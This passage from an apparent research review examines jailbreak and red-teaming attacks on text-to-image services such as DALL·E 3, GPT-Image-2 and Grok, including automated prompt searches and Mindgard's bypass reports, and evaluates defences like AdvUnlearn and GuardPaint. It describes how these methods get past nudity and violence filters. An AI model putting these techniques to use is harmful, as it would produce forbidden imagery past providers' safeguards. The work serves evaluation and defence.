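The last column is Gemini, the judge that Kharlapenko and colleagues chose for their own work. They gave it strict written criteria, had it score each picture from 0 to 1, and counted 0.7 or more as a success. The comparison somewhat favours Gemini, because they chose many of the nudity pictures by Gemini's score and oversampled those with high scores. This shouldn't affect Gemini's precision, but it probably raises its measured recall, since the sample has too few of the pictures that Gemini wrongly scored low.

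Even with a good judge, the reported success rate depends heavily on the threshold. On a set of 582 pictures, people labelled 216 (37%) as explicit. At a threshold of 0.7, Gemini had a precision of 70% and a recall of 84%, so it flagged about 45% of the pictures. At 0.8, precision rose to 95% but recall fell to 39%, and it flagged about 15%. A paper that used the higher threshold would report about a third of the success rate it would get with the lower one, for the same pictures.

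When used as judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or returned an error on 261 of the 582 pictures, and GPT-4.1 refused 242. The more capable models that did return judgments agreed with Gemini on 75% to 84% of pictures.

Human annotators also disagree with one another. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For nudity it was 0.46 to 0.57, depending on the service. For other content on DALL·E 3 it ranged from 0.24 for hate to 0.38 for self-injury. The annotators were members of the research team and had little guidance on how to classify the pictures. A "human-verified" success therefore means that these annotators found the picture explicit, and another group might have judged some borderline pictures differently.

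### Rescoring earlier attacks

Kharlapenko and colleagues then ran three earlier methods, all of which train a language model to write prompts. They used the judges those methods normally use and had Gemini score the same output. Two of the runs used a local test system made up of an open FLUX.2 model and OpenAI's moderation classifiers for prompts and pictures.

FGPI, whose developers had reported 85.71% success on DALL·E 3, succeeded on 55 of 75 prompts (73.3%) according to its local judge. Gemini confirmed 5 of the 75 (6.7%). The success rate of a curiosity-driven method, first designed for language models, fell from 100% to zero. Gemini's misses could explain these drops only if it missed successes at a far higher rate on the local system than on the services.

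*Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* introduced the third method, RPG-RT. On DALL·E 3, it succeeded for 17 of 33 prompts (52%) with NudeNet as the judge, but with Gemini only 3 pictures from 990 requests (0.3%) counted as successes. The drop is smaller than these percentages suggest, because the first is a share of prompts and the second a share of requests. The three pictures came from at most three prompts, or 9% of the 33, so most of the successes still disappeared.

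NudeNet misses most nudity in DALL·E 3's pictures, so it would normally understate a success rate. It overstated the rate here, probably because RPG-RT trained on NudeNet's classifications and learned to produce pictures that NudeNet wrongly flags.

Training the same methods on Gemini's scores improved their results. On the local system with a lenient moderation threshold, the share of pictures that Gemini accepted rose from zero to 13.0% for the curiosity-driven method and from 2.9% to 8.3% for FGPI. For RPG-RT on DALL·E 3, it rose from 0.3% to 1.7%. So part of the earlier failure came from the reward, not the search method.

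The local gains disappeared under stricter moderation. When the researchers lowered the classifier's blocking threshold from 0.85 to 0.05, so that it blocked much more, the success rates of FGPI and the curiosity-driven method both fell to zero with the same image generator. Training directly against the strict version didn't help, because there were almost no successful examples to learn from. During the collection of training data for FGPI, 1,444 requests to the lenient system produced 51 successful pictures, while 1,550 requests to the strict one produced 3.

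RPG-RT's remaining successes on DALL·E 3 depended on the human-written prompts it started from. Most of its successful prompts repeated or lightly recombined parts of those prompts, and when Kharlapenko and colleagues gave it simpler starting prompts, it had no successes. APT's results similarly depended on a phrase its developers wrote by hand.

### Three methods with no successes on DALL·E 3

SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt all rewrite prompts without access to the target's weights. Kharlapenko and colleagues first checked that their versions of these methods worked on open models. SneakyPrompt succeeded on 100% of prompts, PGJ on 96% and MACPrompt on 92%, compared with published rates of 100%, 100% and 96% respectively. On DALL·E 3, all three had a human-verified success rate of zero.

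The judge can't explain this drop, because the methods' own judges also counted no successes on DALL·E 3. The difference must come from the target, or from changes that Kharlapenko and colleagues had to make in their "best effort" reproductions. They ran the official code for SneakyPrompt but rebuilt MACPrompt from its description. For both PGJ and MACPrompt, they replaced the original prompt-writing model because current commercial models refuse the task.

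SneakyPrompt's zero success rate is the most convincing, but its test set has only about 200 prompts, and zero successes in 200 trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%. The 2026 test of DALL·E 3 doesn't contradict the success that SneakyPrompt reported on DALL·E 2 in 2023.

DREAM learns a distribution of successful prompts, but Kharlapenko and colleagues tested only prompts that had already been published. They took 1,024 from each of two settings. Gemini classified 0.8% as successes on DALL·E 3, and none worked on GPT-Image-2. The prompts were made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with added filters, so the results show how well they transfer to other models, not what DREAM would achieve if trained directly against DALL·E 3.

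Kharlapenko and colleagues did not include gradient-guided white-box attacks in their main comparisons. They cite P4D and MMA-Diffusion as background but don't report running prompts from either attack on the services. The nearest earlier evidence is Chin and colleagues' 2024 test, in which 8.77% of a preselected set of P4D prompts worked on DALL·E 3. Nobody has measured how many of those prompts would still work, or how many of the resulting pictures White Circle's annotators would call explicit.

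### RISE's own success rates

RISE uses a language model with its refusals removed to write general instructions for composing prompts, and repeatedly revises the instructions that produce the highest-scoring pictures. It needs no gradients. After up to 2,500 requests to a service, it keeps the five best sets of instructions and sends another 1,500 requests using new prompts written with them.

Each prompt gets three pictures and counts as a success if at least one is explicit. These are the rates for nudity, first according to Gemini and then after people had checked:

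| Service | During the search, Gemini | During the search, people | With the best instructions, Gemini | With the best instructions, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 11.84% | 5.16% | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 10.28% | 5.72% | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 2.32% | 1.52% | 5.06% | 3.27% |
| Leonardo.ai | 46.10% | 40.1% | not run | not run |

Leonardo.ai's 40.1% failure rate comes from the search itself, so it should be compared with 5.16%, 5.72% and 1.52%, not with the higher rates that followed. Leonardo.ai failed about seven times as often as Nano Banana 2 and 26 times as often as GPT-Image-2, which the researchers tested at its default moderation setting.

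Human checking made a large difference even though the researchers had tuned the judge for this task. On DALL·E 3, people confirmed only 55% of the prompts that Gemini had counted as successful with the best instructions. The human-verified rates may also be slightly low, because Gemini screened the pictures first and people were unlikely to see explicit ones it missed.

A rate per prompt is also higher than a rate per picture. If 13.33% of prompts produce at least one explicit picture out of three, as few as 4.4% of the pictures could be explicit. For GPT-Image-2, whose rate per prompt is 3.27%, the share could be as low as 1.1%. That 3.27% is at most about 16 prompts, because the 1,500 requests cover at most 500 prompts. The paper gives no error bars for any of the services.

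RISE clearly found failures that the older methods missed, but comparing 13.33% with zero exaggerates its lead because RISE trained on Gemini's scores, while most of the older methods aimed at other targets. The closest to a fair comparison is with RPG-RT retrained on Gemini's scores, which succeeded with 1.7% of its pictures on DALL·E 3. Gemini's 24.44% for RISE means that at least 8.1% of RISE's pictures succeeded, nearly five times the rate.

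The researchers also had a stake in the result. They invented RISE, wrote the success criteria and labelled the pictures, and they don't mention hiding which method had made each picture during labelling. White Circle also has a commercial interest in finding that services are vulnerable. An explicit picture from a service that bans such content is a failure whoever finds it, so none of this casts doubt on the failures. It matters more for borderline pictures and for the ranking of methods, both of which an outside group could check with the same pictures.

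### Other kinds of content

For violence, hate, self-injury and suicide, Gemini flagged too many pictures for people to review them all. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore estimated the success rate by multiplying the share of prompts that Gemini counted as successes by its precision on a labelled sample. For violence prompts on Nano Banana 2, for example, that share was 54.9% and the precision was 38%, so the estimate is 20.9%.

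| Content | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

People checked every success counted in the 0.9% rate for self-injury on DALL·E 3. The other numbers are estimates and are probably too low, because the correction removes Gemini's false alarms but doesn't add back the pictures Gemini missed. They are also less certain than the nudity results, because a single person labelled a sample of 60 pictures per run for hate and suicide on the two newer models, and the three annotators of the DALL·E 3 sample often disagreed about hate.

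The services rank differently depending on the type of content. GPT-Image-2 was the most resistant to producing nudity but failed on violence more often than DALL·E 3, the older OpenAI model. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers switched to a different language model to write the violence and self-injury prompts for DALL·E 3 after their usual one found too few that worked. But it shows why readers would learn little about a service from a single rate for "unsafe pictures".

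*Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (Kern, 2026), a Swiss news site's article on the audit, says in its summary that newer models are reportedly even more vulnerable to prompts for forbidden nude pictures. For OpenAI's models the audit found the opposite, with 3.27% on the newer GPT-Image-2 and 13.33% on DALL·E 3.

### Benchmarks and the developer's own test

A shared benchmark could settle some of these disputes by fixing the prompts, the judge and the denominator. *JailbreakDiffBench*, which Jin and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, attempts to provide one for diffusion models. Kharlapenko and colleagues cite it as related work but use their own criteria and labels, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. They also left out Midjourney because it has no public interface suitable for controlled tests, an obstacle for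 any benchmark of commercial services.

Developers can run tests that outsiders can't, because they can see the pictures that their safeguards block. OpenAI ran such a test on ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. It wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures in every category it tracks, and generated the pictures even where a safeguard would have stopped them. An automated grader then judged each picture ten times and took the consensus.

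| Mode | Pictures | Judged to break policy | Caught by prompt check | Caught by image check | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,112 | 685 (22.0%) | 529 | 598 | 27 |
| Thinking | 6,944 | 464 (6.7%) | 222 | 357 | 58 |

In thinking mode, the system reasons about a request before generating a picture, and OpenAI trained it to turn harmful requests into safe ones. It produced far fewer forbidden pictures in this mode, but the two checks missed 12.5% of the forbidden pictures it did produce, compared with 3.9% in standard mode. As a result, the share of all pictures that were forbidden and would have reached the user was nearly the same in both modes, at about 0.9% in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode.

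The test also measures the prompt check and the image check separately, which a tester outside the company can't do. In standard mode, the prompt check caught 60 forbidden pictures that the image check missed, and the image check caught 129 that the prompt check missed.

These rates look similar to RISE's result for GPT-Image-2, where at least 1.1% of pictures were explicit, but the tests were very different. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts covering all categories, while RISE adapted its prompts to the service and, in its main test, looked only for nudity. OpenAI's numbers also depend on an automated grader. If the grader and the image check make similar mistakes, forbidden pictures that both miss would be counted as safe, and the true number of misses would be higher than 27.

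### Plain-language prompts

A search isn't always necessary. Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, tested prompts written by hand in ordinary language. They tried five kinds of rewording on four public systems in April 2026, with 150 attempts for each combination:

| System | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
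| Gemini | 50.00% | 71.33% |
| Sora | 49.33% | 74.00% |
| Grok | 54.00% | 73.67% |
| Qwen | 51.33% | 69.33% |

The same kind of rewording worked best on all four systems. The paper's headline figure of 74.47% comes from a test on Stable Diffusion, not on any of these services.

Gemini's rates are much higher than the 9.47% that RISE achieved on Nano Banana 2, also Google's image generator for Gemini. It seems unlikely that a few handwritten patterns work five to seven times as often as an automated search with thousands of requests. Different definitions of success probably account for much of the gap. Mustafa and colleagues relied on existing safety checkers and their own inspection, and acknowledge that these may not match the services' policies or other people's judgment. Kharlapenko and colleagues counted only explicit pictures and rejected borderline ones. The two teams also tested different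 content, and may have tested different versions of the model.

The counts are unclear too. Four of the twenty published percentages, including Grok's 73.67%, don't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 150. All four match whole numbers out of 300, so perhaps two people scored each attempt or each attempt produced two pictures, but the paper doesn't explain this.

Mustafa and colleagues compared their prompts with optimised ones on Stable Diffusion, using three automatic judges and counting a prompt as successful if any of four pictures succeeded. The averages they print for their own prompts don't match the individual results. When recalculated from those results, the success rates for the five kinds of rewording averaged between 45.5% and 71.6%. UnlearnDiffAtk averaged 73.3%, MMA-Diffusion 77.8% and PLA 86.6%. The best plain wording was nearly as successful as UnlearnDiffAtk,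 a white-box attack. But the comparison doesn't include the original prompts, and Stable Diffusion often produces unsafe pictures from I2P prompts without an attack.

The strongest conclusion from this study is that plain rewording can get all four services to produce some restricted pictures. Independent annotators would need to apply each service's own rules to determine whether this happens in half of attempts or one in twenty.

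### Mindgard's reports on ChatGPT and Grok

Security companies also publish individual failures. Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems, told OpenAI on 28 January 2026 that ChatGPT had produced sexualised pictures of fictitious and real people. It published the finding on 19 February, according to the timeline in its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026).

A separate finding in June received more attention. The BBC reported that Mindgard's researchers had used a slightly altered version of a popular, humorous prompt to get sexual and graphically violent pictures from the public version of ChatGPT. The prompt didn't explicitly ask for such material, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt" and uses several layers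 of protection, according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026).

The fix seems to have been partial. The researchers said small changes to the prompt could still produce disturbing pictures, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). A safeguard against one type of prompt can stop most people who copy such a prompt from the internet but still fail against someone who keeps editing the prompt.

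In July, Mindgard said the technique also worked on SpaceXAI's Grok. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that journalists saw a video of it working, but Grok repeatedly refused the prompt when they tried it themselves. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. SpaceXAI didn't respond to a request for comment. Its terms of service warn that Grok may produce sexual or violent output in response to some prompts, so a picture that would clearly break OpenAI's rules might not break SpaceXAI's.

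Mindgard's success and the journalists' refusals are compatible. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a prompt works on 2% of attempts, someone who tries it five times has about a 10% chance of seeing a forbidden picture, compared with 87% for someone who tries it 100 times. A tester also learns little about the true rate from five refusals in a row, which would happen about 5% of the time even if the prompt worked on 45% of attempts.

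A published failure proves that the safeguards can fail, which is enough reason for a company to fix the problem. It gives no success rate unless the testers also report how many attempts they made and how they chose the prompts. The news reports on ChatGPT and Grok don't include that information. Any rate would also soon go out of date, since OpenAI changed its safeguards in response to the ChatGPT report.

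How often ordinary users obtain such pictures also depends on how many people try and how long they persist. A search like RISE sends thousands of requests, many of which the service blocks, and a company could notice that pattern and close the account. OpenAI describes suspending some accounts for repeated misuse in its discussion of biological risks. Outsiders can't calculate the rate for ordinary users because they have no records of ordinary use. OpenAI has such records, but its published test used only prompts designed to cause violations, and the company warns that the results don't represent normal traffic.

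## Trials of defences against optimised prompts

Defenders use these attacks to train and test safeguards. The easiest test reuses prompts already optimised on another model. An adapted test runs the search again on the defended system, ideally with an objective that takes the defence into account. The two tests can give very different results, since a reused prompt may fail only because it was optimised on different weights.

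### AdvUnlearn

ESD trains a model on the concept's plain name, which leaves P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk free to find other wordings. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, put the search for those wordings inside the training. Several of them had also developed UnlearnDiffAtk. Their method, AdvUnlearn, nests one optimisation problem inside another:

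$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_{\text{u}}(\theta, c^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c^* = \underset{\lVert c' - c_e \rVert_0 \le \epsilon}{\arg\min}\; \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta, c')$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights being trained, $c_e$ is the concept to erase, such as "church", and $c'$ is a prompt that differs from $c_e$ by at most $\epsilon$ tokens. The inner problem is to find the $c'$ that best brings the concept back under the current weights. It uses P4D's loss, which is low when the model being trained, given $c'$, estimates nearly the same noise as the original model would for "church". The outer problem is to change the weights so that this prompt also steers the picture away from churches.

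In each of 1,000 rounds, the program puts a random embedding in front of the concept's name, improves it with 30 gradient steps, and then updates the model's weights once. Each round starts from a new random embedding because the old one was fitted to weights that have since changed. The search never converts the embedding to a real token, so the model also trains against inputs that nobody could type.

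The researchers first retrained the noise predictor, as ESD does, and the pictures became noticeably worse. They therefore added a term that preserves ordinary pictures:

$$\ell_{\text{u}}(\theta, c^*) = \ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c^*) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \tilde c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t, \tilde c) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

The prompts $\tilde c$ come from a list of 243 harmless prompts of the form "a photo of [object]", and $\theta_0$ is the original weights. The term, weighted by $\gamma$, penalises any change in how the model responds to these prompts.

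The table shows the effect of each choice when the researchers erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran a new UnlearnDiffAtk attack on each version. FID measures the statistical distance between generated pictures and real photographs, so a lower score is better.

| Method | Part retrained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | none | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | noise predictor | 73.24% | 18.18 |
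| ESD with adversarial training | noise predictor | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| The same with the quality term | noise predictor | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Adding the quality term to adversarial training of the noise predictor undid most of the gain in robustness. Training the text encoder instead gave a much better compromise between robustness and image quality. Plain ESD on the text encoder has the lowest attack success rate in the table, but only because it damaged the model's pictures in general. EraseDiff, another erasure method in the same tests, held the attack success rate to 2.11%, but its FID was 233.31 and it drew much the same picture whatever the prompt, so the low rate is little evidence of a useful defence.

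AdvUnlearn's robustness also came with a lower CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match ordinary captions. The score fell from 0.311 to 0.290, compared with 0.302 for ESD. Raising the weight $\gamma$ improved the CLIP score but weakened the defence. At 0.1 the attack succeeded 13.18% of the time with a CLIP score of 0.282, and at 0.7 it succeeded 36.63% of the time with a score of 0.300. Robustness also depended on the list of harmless prompts, from which the researchers had a language model remove any that might lead to nudity. Without that step, attack success rose from 21.13% to 38.03%, presumably because the quality term preserved some of what the training was meant to remove.

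One round takes 78.57 seconds on a single GPU, so the full training takes about 22 hours. A faster version with one inner step instead of 30 takes a little over three hours, and the attack then succeeds 28.87% of the time.

Objects and styles were easier to erase than nudity. UnlearnDiffAtk brought back Van Gogh's style for 2% of prompts, compared with 36% on ESD, churches for 6%, compared with 60%, and parachutes for 14%, compared with 58%. The FID stayed between 16.96 and 18.06 in these tests, and the images still showed most of what else the prompts described. For example, when asked for a garbage truck in a parking lot, the model drew the parking lot without the truck.

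The retrained encoder also works in other generators, but less well the more they differ from the one it was trained with. It cut the success rate of nudity attacks from 95.74% to 16.20% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper, a community model.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tried an attack that learns a continuous embedding from example pictures. It succeeded on 39.44% of the nudity prompts, 36% of the church prompts and 48% of the parachute prompts. The noise predictor can therefore still generate content that the text encoder no longer steers it towards.

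### Receler

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) had already combined erasure with adversarial training. It freezes the generator and adds small networks, called erasers, that correct the output of the cross-attention layers. Training alternates between learning embeddings that bring the erased concept back and adjusting the erasers to counteract those embeddings. Another loss term penalises changes to parts of the picture that the concept doesn't occupy.

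Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, tested Receler by erasing ten kinds of object, one at a time. A detector still found the erased object in 2.5% of pictures from plain prompts and 10% from paraphrased ones, compared with 12.5% and 39.4% for ESD-u. Recognition of the other nine kinds fell from 87.33% to 81.58%. They also ran 380 Ring-A-Bell prompts, and 4.21% succeeded.

### Semantic Surgery

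Xiong and colleagues proposed a defence of their own that leaves the weights alone and edits the prompt's embedding before the first denoising step. They represent a concept by a direction $\Delta e$, the embedding of its name minus the embedding of an empty prompt. The cosine $\alpha$ between this direction and the prompt's embedding $e$ shows how strongly the prompt expresses the concept. A steep S-shaped function $\sigma$ turns the cosine into a score, and the program subtracts that share of the direction:

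$$\hat\rho = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\alpha - \beta}{0.02}\right), \qquad e' = e - \hat\rho\,\Delta e$$

The threshold $\beta$ depends on the task, and prompts that score below 0.5 pass unchanged. For example, a prompt whose cosine is 0.06 above the threshold scores 0.95 and loses nearly all of the concept, while one that is 0.04 below it scores 0.12 and keeps its embedding. An optional second pass runs a detector on the finished picture, in case the concept appears even though the prompt didn't mention it, as trees often do beside a road. If the detector finds the concept, the program edits the embedding again and regenerates the picture.

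With the second pass on, NudeNet's detections across all of I2P fell from 751 to 1, compared with 159 for Receler. The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell slightly, from 31.34 to 30.75 out of 100, and the FID improved.

Xiong and colleagues ran their adversarial tests without Semantic Surgery's second pass. Four of the 380 Ring-A-Bell prompts (1.05%) succeeded, compared with 3.95% for MACE, an erasure method, 55.80% for SAFREE, which also acts during generation, and 78.68% for SLD. But Semantic Surgery is almost ideally suited to stopping Ring-A-Bell, which makes prompts by pushing an embedding far along the concept direction. Semantic Surgery checks for prompts that lie far along nearly the same direction.

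A white-box version of UnlearnDiffAtk, which the researchers describe as aware of the defence, succeeded 0.0% of the time. The paper doesn't report how many prompts this figure covers or give results for any other defence under the same attack, so the figure is hard to interpret.

The attacks may also have failed because the search had too little gradient to follow. The slope of the score is 12.5 at the threshold, but only about 0.002 when the cosine is 0.2 above it, so a gradient search that starts with a strongly worded prompt gets almost no signal towards weaker wording. Chin and colleagues met a similar effect, information obfuscation, when P4D found more failures in SLD with the safeguard switched off during the search. Xiong and colleagues report that the failed attacks kept triggering high scores, which they consider useful for detecting attackers, but a search stuck on the flat part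 of the curve would also produce high scores. Searching with the edit switched off, or penalising the cosine directly, would help to show whether the defence is robust or the search was stuck. The paper's account of the attack mentions neither test.

The paper also offers a proof of robustness, meaning that small changes to an embedding cause only small changes in the edited embedding. The proof does not cover the jumps that occur where a concept crosses the 0.5 cut-off, which an adapted attack would target.

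### Screening the prompt

The simplest screen is a perplexity filter. The perplexities that Liu and colleagues measured suggest that a limit loose enough to admit users' own prompts would block a prompt with the white-box attacks' average perplexity but admit one with APT's average. Such a filter would score very well in a test that replayed gibberish prompts, but would do little against a language model that had learned to write naturally. This is an inference from averages, not the result of a trial.

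A screen can also examine the prompt's embedding, which is what the generator responds to. GuardT2I, which shares authors with *MMA-Diffusion*, uses a language model to translate the embedding back into ordinary text and then checks the translation. If a string of nonsense has the embedding of "a church on a hill", the translation should mention a church.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, compare the prompt's embedding with stored examples instead. A small network first reshapes CLIP's embeddings so that harmful and harmless prompts lie further apart. The program then retrieves the 11 nearest harmful examples and the 11 nearest harmless ones, and scores the prompt by its distance from both groups. They reason that an attacker can easily move a prompt away from one forbidden phrase, but will find it harder to make the prompt resemble harmless prompts in general.

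The system generates a picture even when the prompt is suspicious. It then alters one patch at a time to find which ones make the picture resemble the harmful examples, and blurs those. SneakyPrompt therefore gets no refusals to learn from. APT would be less affected because it scores pictures.

The tests reused stored prompts from earlier work, with no attack adapted to the defence. The first four columns of figures show how much each safeguard reduced the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected, compared with undefended Stable Diffusion. The last column shows how many prompts, with Disciplined Diffusion on, still produced a picture that Stable Diffusion's image checker flagged as harmful.

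| Prompts | Image checker | ESD | SLD-Max | Disciplined Diffusion | Still judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt, real words | 71.2% | 84.2% | 81.8% | 99.5% | 18% |
| SneakyPrompt, nonsense strings | 71.4% | 85.3% | 80.3% | 98.4% | 20% |
| I2P, sexual | 74.7% | 63.9% | 82.6% | 96.7% | 14% |
| NSFW-56k | 72.9% | 74.4% | 73.6% | 99.7% | 17% |

The same defence therefore appears nearly perfect under one judge but lets through about one prompt in six under the other. Blurring might explain some of the difference, if it hides the details that NudeNet detects but leaves the picture as a whole recognisable.

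Other results in the paper are inconsistent. A later table lists a removal rate of 92.8% for the full method on SneakyPrompt, which matches neither set above, and 74.5% for a version that blocks every flagged prompt. But the screen flags 99% of SneakyPrompt's prompts, so blocking them should remove nearly everything. On harmless captions, the CLIP score fell only slightly, from 24.56 to 24.45. The paper doesn't report how many of those captions the screen flagged.

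### Repairing the picture

Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026), in *GuardPaint*, check the picture shortly before the generator finishes it. In the recommended setting, a classifier called the auditor examines the decoded picture at the last two denoising steps and marks any unsafe region. A second model redraws that region in five ways, and each repair gets a score:

$$u = (S - S_0 - 0.01)^+ \cdot \mathbf{1}[P \ge \tau_P] \cdot \mathbf{1}[F \ge \tau_F] \cdot B$$

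$S$ and $S_0$ are the auditor's safety scores with and without the repair, and the plus sign turns negative values into zero. The two middle factors are 1 if the picture's quality $P$ and its match to the prompt $F$ reach their thresholds, and 0 otherwise. $B$ is the auditor's confidence that the repair suppresses the unsafe content. Suppose $S_0$ is 0.40. A repair with a safety score of 0.90 gets zero if the picture no longer matches the prompt. A repair with a safety score of 0.70 that passes both thresholds and has a $B$ of 0.9 gets 0.27, so it wins.

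If every repair scores zero, the program keeps the original picture. This protects harmless pictures from bad edits, but when the repairs to an unsafe picture fail, the program lets through a picture that an ordinary checker would block.

| Generator and attack | Without GuardPaint | With GuardPaint |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DACA | 8.25% | 1.94% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 1.79% |
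| SDXL, MMA-Diffusion | 5.25% | 3.92% |
| FLUX.1, SneakyPrompt | 8.25% | 6.99% |
| FLUX.1, MMA-Diffusion | 4.25% | 2.44% |

DACA has a language model rewrite the prompt in innocent-sounding terms. Dhoot and colleagues took the undefended rates from *JailbreakDiffBench* instead of measuring them again. Those rates are all multiples of 0.25%, as they would be for 400 prompts, but none of the defended rates is. The two sets of rates therefore seem to come from different numbers of prompts, and the small differences between them on SDXL and FLUX.1 could be due to chance.

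Scores for how well pictures matched their prompts stayed within 0.05 of the baseline. On held-out pictures, the auditor recognised 97% of the safe ones but only 78% of those with nudity. A repair adds seven or eight seconds per checked step on the older models and about 20 on FLUX.1, while for a harmless picture only the check adds time. The attacks weren't aimed at the auditor. Dhoot and colleagues call attacks that are aimed at it an "open threat".

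### What new searches found

AdvUnlearn provides the clearest comparison between replayed and adapted attacks. APT succeeded on it about 30% of the time when trained on that model, but only about 10% of the time with replayed prompts, each of which had already defeated another safeguarded model. A developer who relied on the replayed prompts would have underestimated the failure rate.

How well a defence works also depends on the kind of search used against it. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk did far worse than APT against AdvUnlearn, although both could use the model's gradients. AdvUnlearn had been trained against P4D's loss. Given enough pictures, UnlearnDiffAtk's loss favours the same prompts as P4D's, although Zhang, Chen and colleagues treat UnlearnDiffAtk as an attack the model hadn't seen. The training gave much less protection against APT, which changes the scene using plain language.

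The results for Receler are similar. Ring-A-Bell's prompts for objects succeeded against it 4.21% of the time, while new searches by APT and P4D for nudity prompts succeeded roughly 40% of the time. Part of the gap may come from the difference in content.

The low failure rate of TEA, the retrained text encoder from Farashah and colleagues, is weak evidence of robustness until someone runs a search like APT on it. TEA seems to be a counterexample because a new search did little better than published prompts, but that search was UnlearnDiffAtk, which also did badly on AdvUnlearn's retrained encoder.

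Replayed prompts are still useful for finding failures. For example, 79% of Ring-A-Bell's prompts get past SLD, which is enough to show that SLD is weak without an adapted attack. But when replayed prompts fail, a developer can't tell from the replay whether the defence is strong or the prompts are out of date.

### Erasure or filters

The best evidence for erasing concepts inside the model comes from AdvUnlearn, which erased styles and objects with little loss of quality, and a new white-box search seldom brought them back. Erasure also adds no time per picture. It is built into the published weights, whereas a user can delete a filter, but this advantage is limited because users can undo some kinds of erasure too. They can replace AdvUnlearn's encoder with the original, or remove Receler's erasers, which are separate modules. ESD's changes are harder to undo because they are spread through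 the noise predictor, but ESD is much easier to attack.

The strongest evidence for filters comes from image-generation services. In OpenAI's own test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in standard mode, the prompt and image checks together missed 27 of 685 forbidden pictures. Kharlapenko and colleagues reduced the successes of two attacks to zero by making the moderation classifiers stricter, without changing the generator. A developer can tighten a filter in minutes, and the filter doesn't alter the pictures it allows, whereas AdvUnlearn makes pictures in general match their prompts slightly less well. However, filters also block some harmless requests, and a limit as strict as the one in the Kharlapenko experiment would probably block many. The accuracy of their classifiers also varies greatly with the content.

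A hosted service can use both an image checker and a concept-erased model such as ESD. In Hsu and colleagues' nudity tests, Stable Diffusion's image checker let through about a third of Ring-A-Bell's successes on the plain model. If it let through the same share on ESD, where the attack succeeded 35.79% of the time, the attack's success rate against both safeguards would be about 12%. The measured rate was 9.47%, so the two worked about as well together as independent safeguards would. But adding ESD to Disciplined Diffusion lowered its removal rate on SneakyPrompt from 99.5% to 95.8%. Ring-A-Bell's search didn't use the checker or ESD's weights, and a search that scored prompts on the combined system might find the cases that both miss.

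## Where the techniques differ from those used on language models

Image researchers adopted the token searches used on language models with few changes. MMA-Diffusion runs GCG at its original settings, and *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (2023) used one black-box framework to attack both text and image generators. The loss had to change because a picture has no opening words to target. Image generation also has no real counterpart to the single suffix that works on many unrelated requests in language-model work, or to the list of refusal phrases used there to judge success.

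Some techniques that work on language models fail on image generators. *SafeGuider* (2025) describes a defence that relies on the embedding CLIP computes for the marker at the end of a prompt. Its developers tried without success to defeat it with a chatbot jailbreak that inserts extra end markers. They attribute the failure to architecture, arguing that earlier tokens count for less in a chatbot's final embedding than in CLIP's. That explanation is probably incomplete, because CLIP's text encoder also processes text from left to right.

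### What the search aims at

A tester who uses GCG doesn't need to know what a harmful answer looks like, because the target is only an agreeable opening and the chatbot writes the rest. Zou and colleagues made the opening repeat the request because, if the target were only a word of agreement, a suffix could change the subject to something harmless and the chatbot would agree to that instead.

A prompt search against an image generator needs an example of the forbidden content, or at least a description of it. P4D gets its example from an unrestricted model, UnlearnDiffAtk from a picture, and Ring-A-Bell from pairs of sentences. The example ties the search to one concept, so tokens that bring back an erased church can't be expected to bring back an erased parachute. With chatbots, refusals of very different requests have enough in common that one suffix can defeat many of them.

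In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) traced this common weakness to the last few tokens of the chat template, just before the reply. A GCG suffix works mainly through the information it sends to those tokens, and the suffixes that dominate them most also work on the most requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues used this finding to make GCG's suffixes up to five times as universal without extra computation. They also found a targeted defence that at least halved the attack's success with little loss of usefulness. Image generators probably have no equally narrow place to defend, because the prompt acts on the picture at every denoising step.

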